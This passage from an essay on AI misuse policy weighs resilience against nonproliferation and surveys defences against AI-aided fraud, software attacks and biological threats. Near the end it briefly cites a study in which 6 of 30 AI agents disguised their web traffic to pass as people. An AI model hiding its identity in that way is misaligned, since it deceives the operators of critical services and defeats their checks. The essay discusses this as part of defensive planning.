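Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 scams, 2% succeed and each success costs the victim $5,000. The total loss is $1 million. If better checks at banks halve the success rate and faster recovery of stolen money halves the loss per success, the total falls to $250,000, even though the criminals have the same models and make as many attempts. But if one success could kill a million people, reducing the average loss is not enough, and adaptation has to work almost every time.

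Kapoor and Narayanan, who opposed licensing in 2023, call their version resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that attempts to stop the spread of AI are brittle because they rely on a single control point. A breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat such a policy and leave a country that had depended on it with few other defences. They also object that restrictions fall on companies and ordinary users who have done nothing wrong.

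Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is software that automatically searches programs for security flaws. It has long been able to do this on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download it. Yet it became mainly a defensive tool, partly because software makers have better access to their own programs than attackers do. The change came with some harm, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early attacks over the internet let 15-year-olds bring down major websites.

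However, software makers are unusually well placed to defend themselves. A school or hospital can't rewrite the programs it uses and may not have anyone to install updates. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that such places will be at real risk. They also admit that governments have so far invested too little in resilience, because it requires many agencies to cooperate.

Others think resilience must be combined with some restrictions. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* argues for targeted limits on certain abilities, such as controls on who can use particular models and for what. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* goes further, describing opposition to restraint as a plan "to die" in any scenario where survival requires restraint. That essay is mostly about extremely powerful future systems, and its proposal for "building the brakes" would have to work before developers released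 those systems, much like Barnett's case for preventing dangerous models from being trained. It offers no way to recall small models that people already have. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why such restrictions can only be temporary. Imagine that making a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks AI behaves like this, since the cost of matching any particular ability keeps falling. She would use the delay to prepare, and calls it an adaptation buffer:

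buffer = date an ability becomes widely available − date people can clearly foresee it.

A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability or by forecasting it sooner. Toner supports modest delays, such as the time companies already keep their newest models private, but not attempts to permanently stop an ability from spreading.

The buffer may be too short for this plan to work. Toner wrote that an ability often moves from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip within a couple of years, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability was only 6 to 12 months. A hospital may need longer than that just to replace its old computers. Toner also warned that somebody might find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer at all. She is pessimistic about how society would fare if several dangerous abilities arrived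 at once.

Better forecasting can gain some time. Toner thought the buffer for biology had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had said its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. The later laboratory trial suggests that this warning may have been premature. A premature warning does little harm if the preparations are useful anyway, although people may take the next one less seriously.

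### Fraud, software and disease

AI makes it easier to write a scam message, but the criminal still has to get paid. Companies can require staff to confirm any unusual payment by calling a colleague on a number already on file, which could interrupt a scheme like the fake-email fraud against Ubiquiti, however convincing the emails were. Families can agree on a code word for emergencies. Banks can delay large first payments to strangers, and they can do this widely because a false alarm only makes a customer wait. Criminals will still persuade some victims to confirm the payment.

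Puri recommends media literacy training and faster reporting of AI incidents. Given the results on images, training people to spot fakes by eye seems unpromising. Teaching them to check a request through another channel would probably help more.

Software defenders need to find flaws before attackers do and then get the repairs onto people's computers. The Firefox attacks described earlier exploited the delay between those two steps. Kapoor and Narayanan want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products, and they want AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. Anthropic's Project Glasswing already gives selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they can repair important software. AI seems to be helping defenders. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data,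 received many false AI-written reports of flaws in 2025, but by 2026 were getting more genuine reports than before AI tools existed.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues also want AI agents to carry identifiers that the operators of critical infrastructure can verify. This resembles registration, but the check takes place at the power station or water utility instead of the user's home. An operator could refuse an agent that has no identifier, or watch it more closely. But an agent can pretend to be a person. In one study, 6 of the 30 agents did so by disguising their web traffic. Some attacks will succeed whatever defenders do, so Toner adds plans for restoring services afterwards.

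Disease is the hardest of the three to defend against. Puri warns that using AI to design and release a biological weapon may be much easier than using it to make a vaccine and distribute it to a whole population, even if governments have far more computing power than the attacker. An outbreak that starts with 10 cases and doubles every five days would reach about 10 million cases after 100 days if nothing slowed it. Developing a vaccine in that time would be remarkably fast, but the vaccine would still come very late.

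By the same arithmetic, health authorities that detect an outbreak thirty days sooner face one sixty-fourth as many cases, because thirty days is six doublings. Toner, who stresses that she isn't an expert in biosecurity, suggests more disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines or antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. Officials can hand out masks even before anyone has identified the disease.

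Other measures make the weapon harder to build. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and having trusted experts look for gaps in the controls by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Even Bostrom thinks targeted steps like these would give partial protection without universal surveillance. He would have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, so laboratories would not need their own machines, and would require background checks for staff in some laboratories. Most of these preparations, especially monitoring and protective equipment, would be worth having even if no one ever used AI to make a pathogen, because they would also help against natural epidemics.
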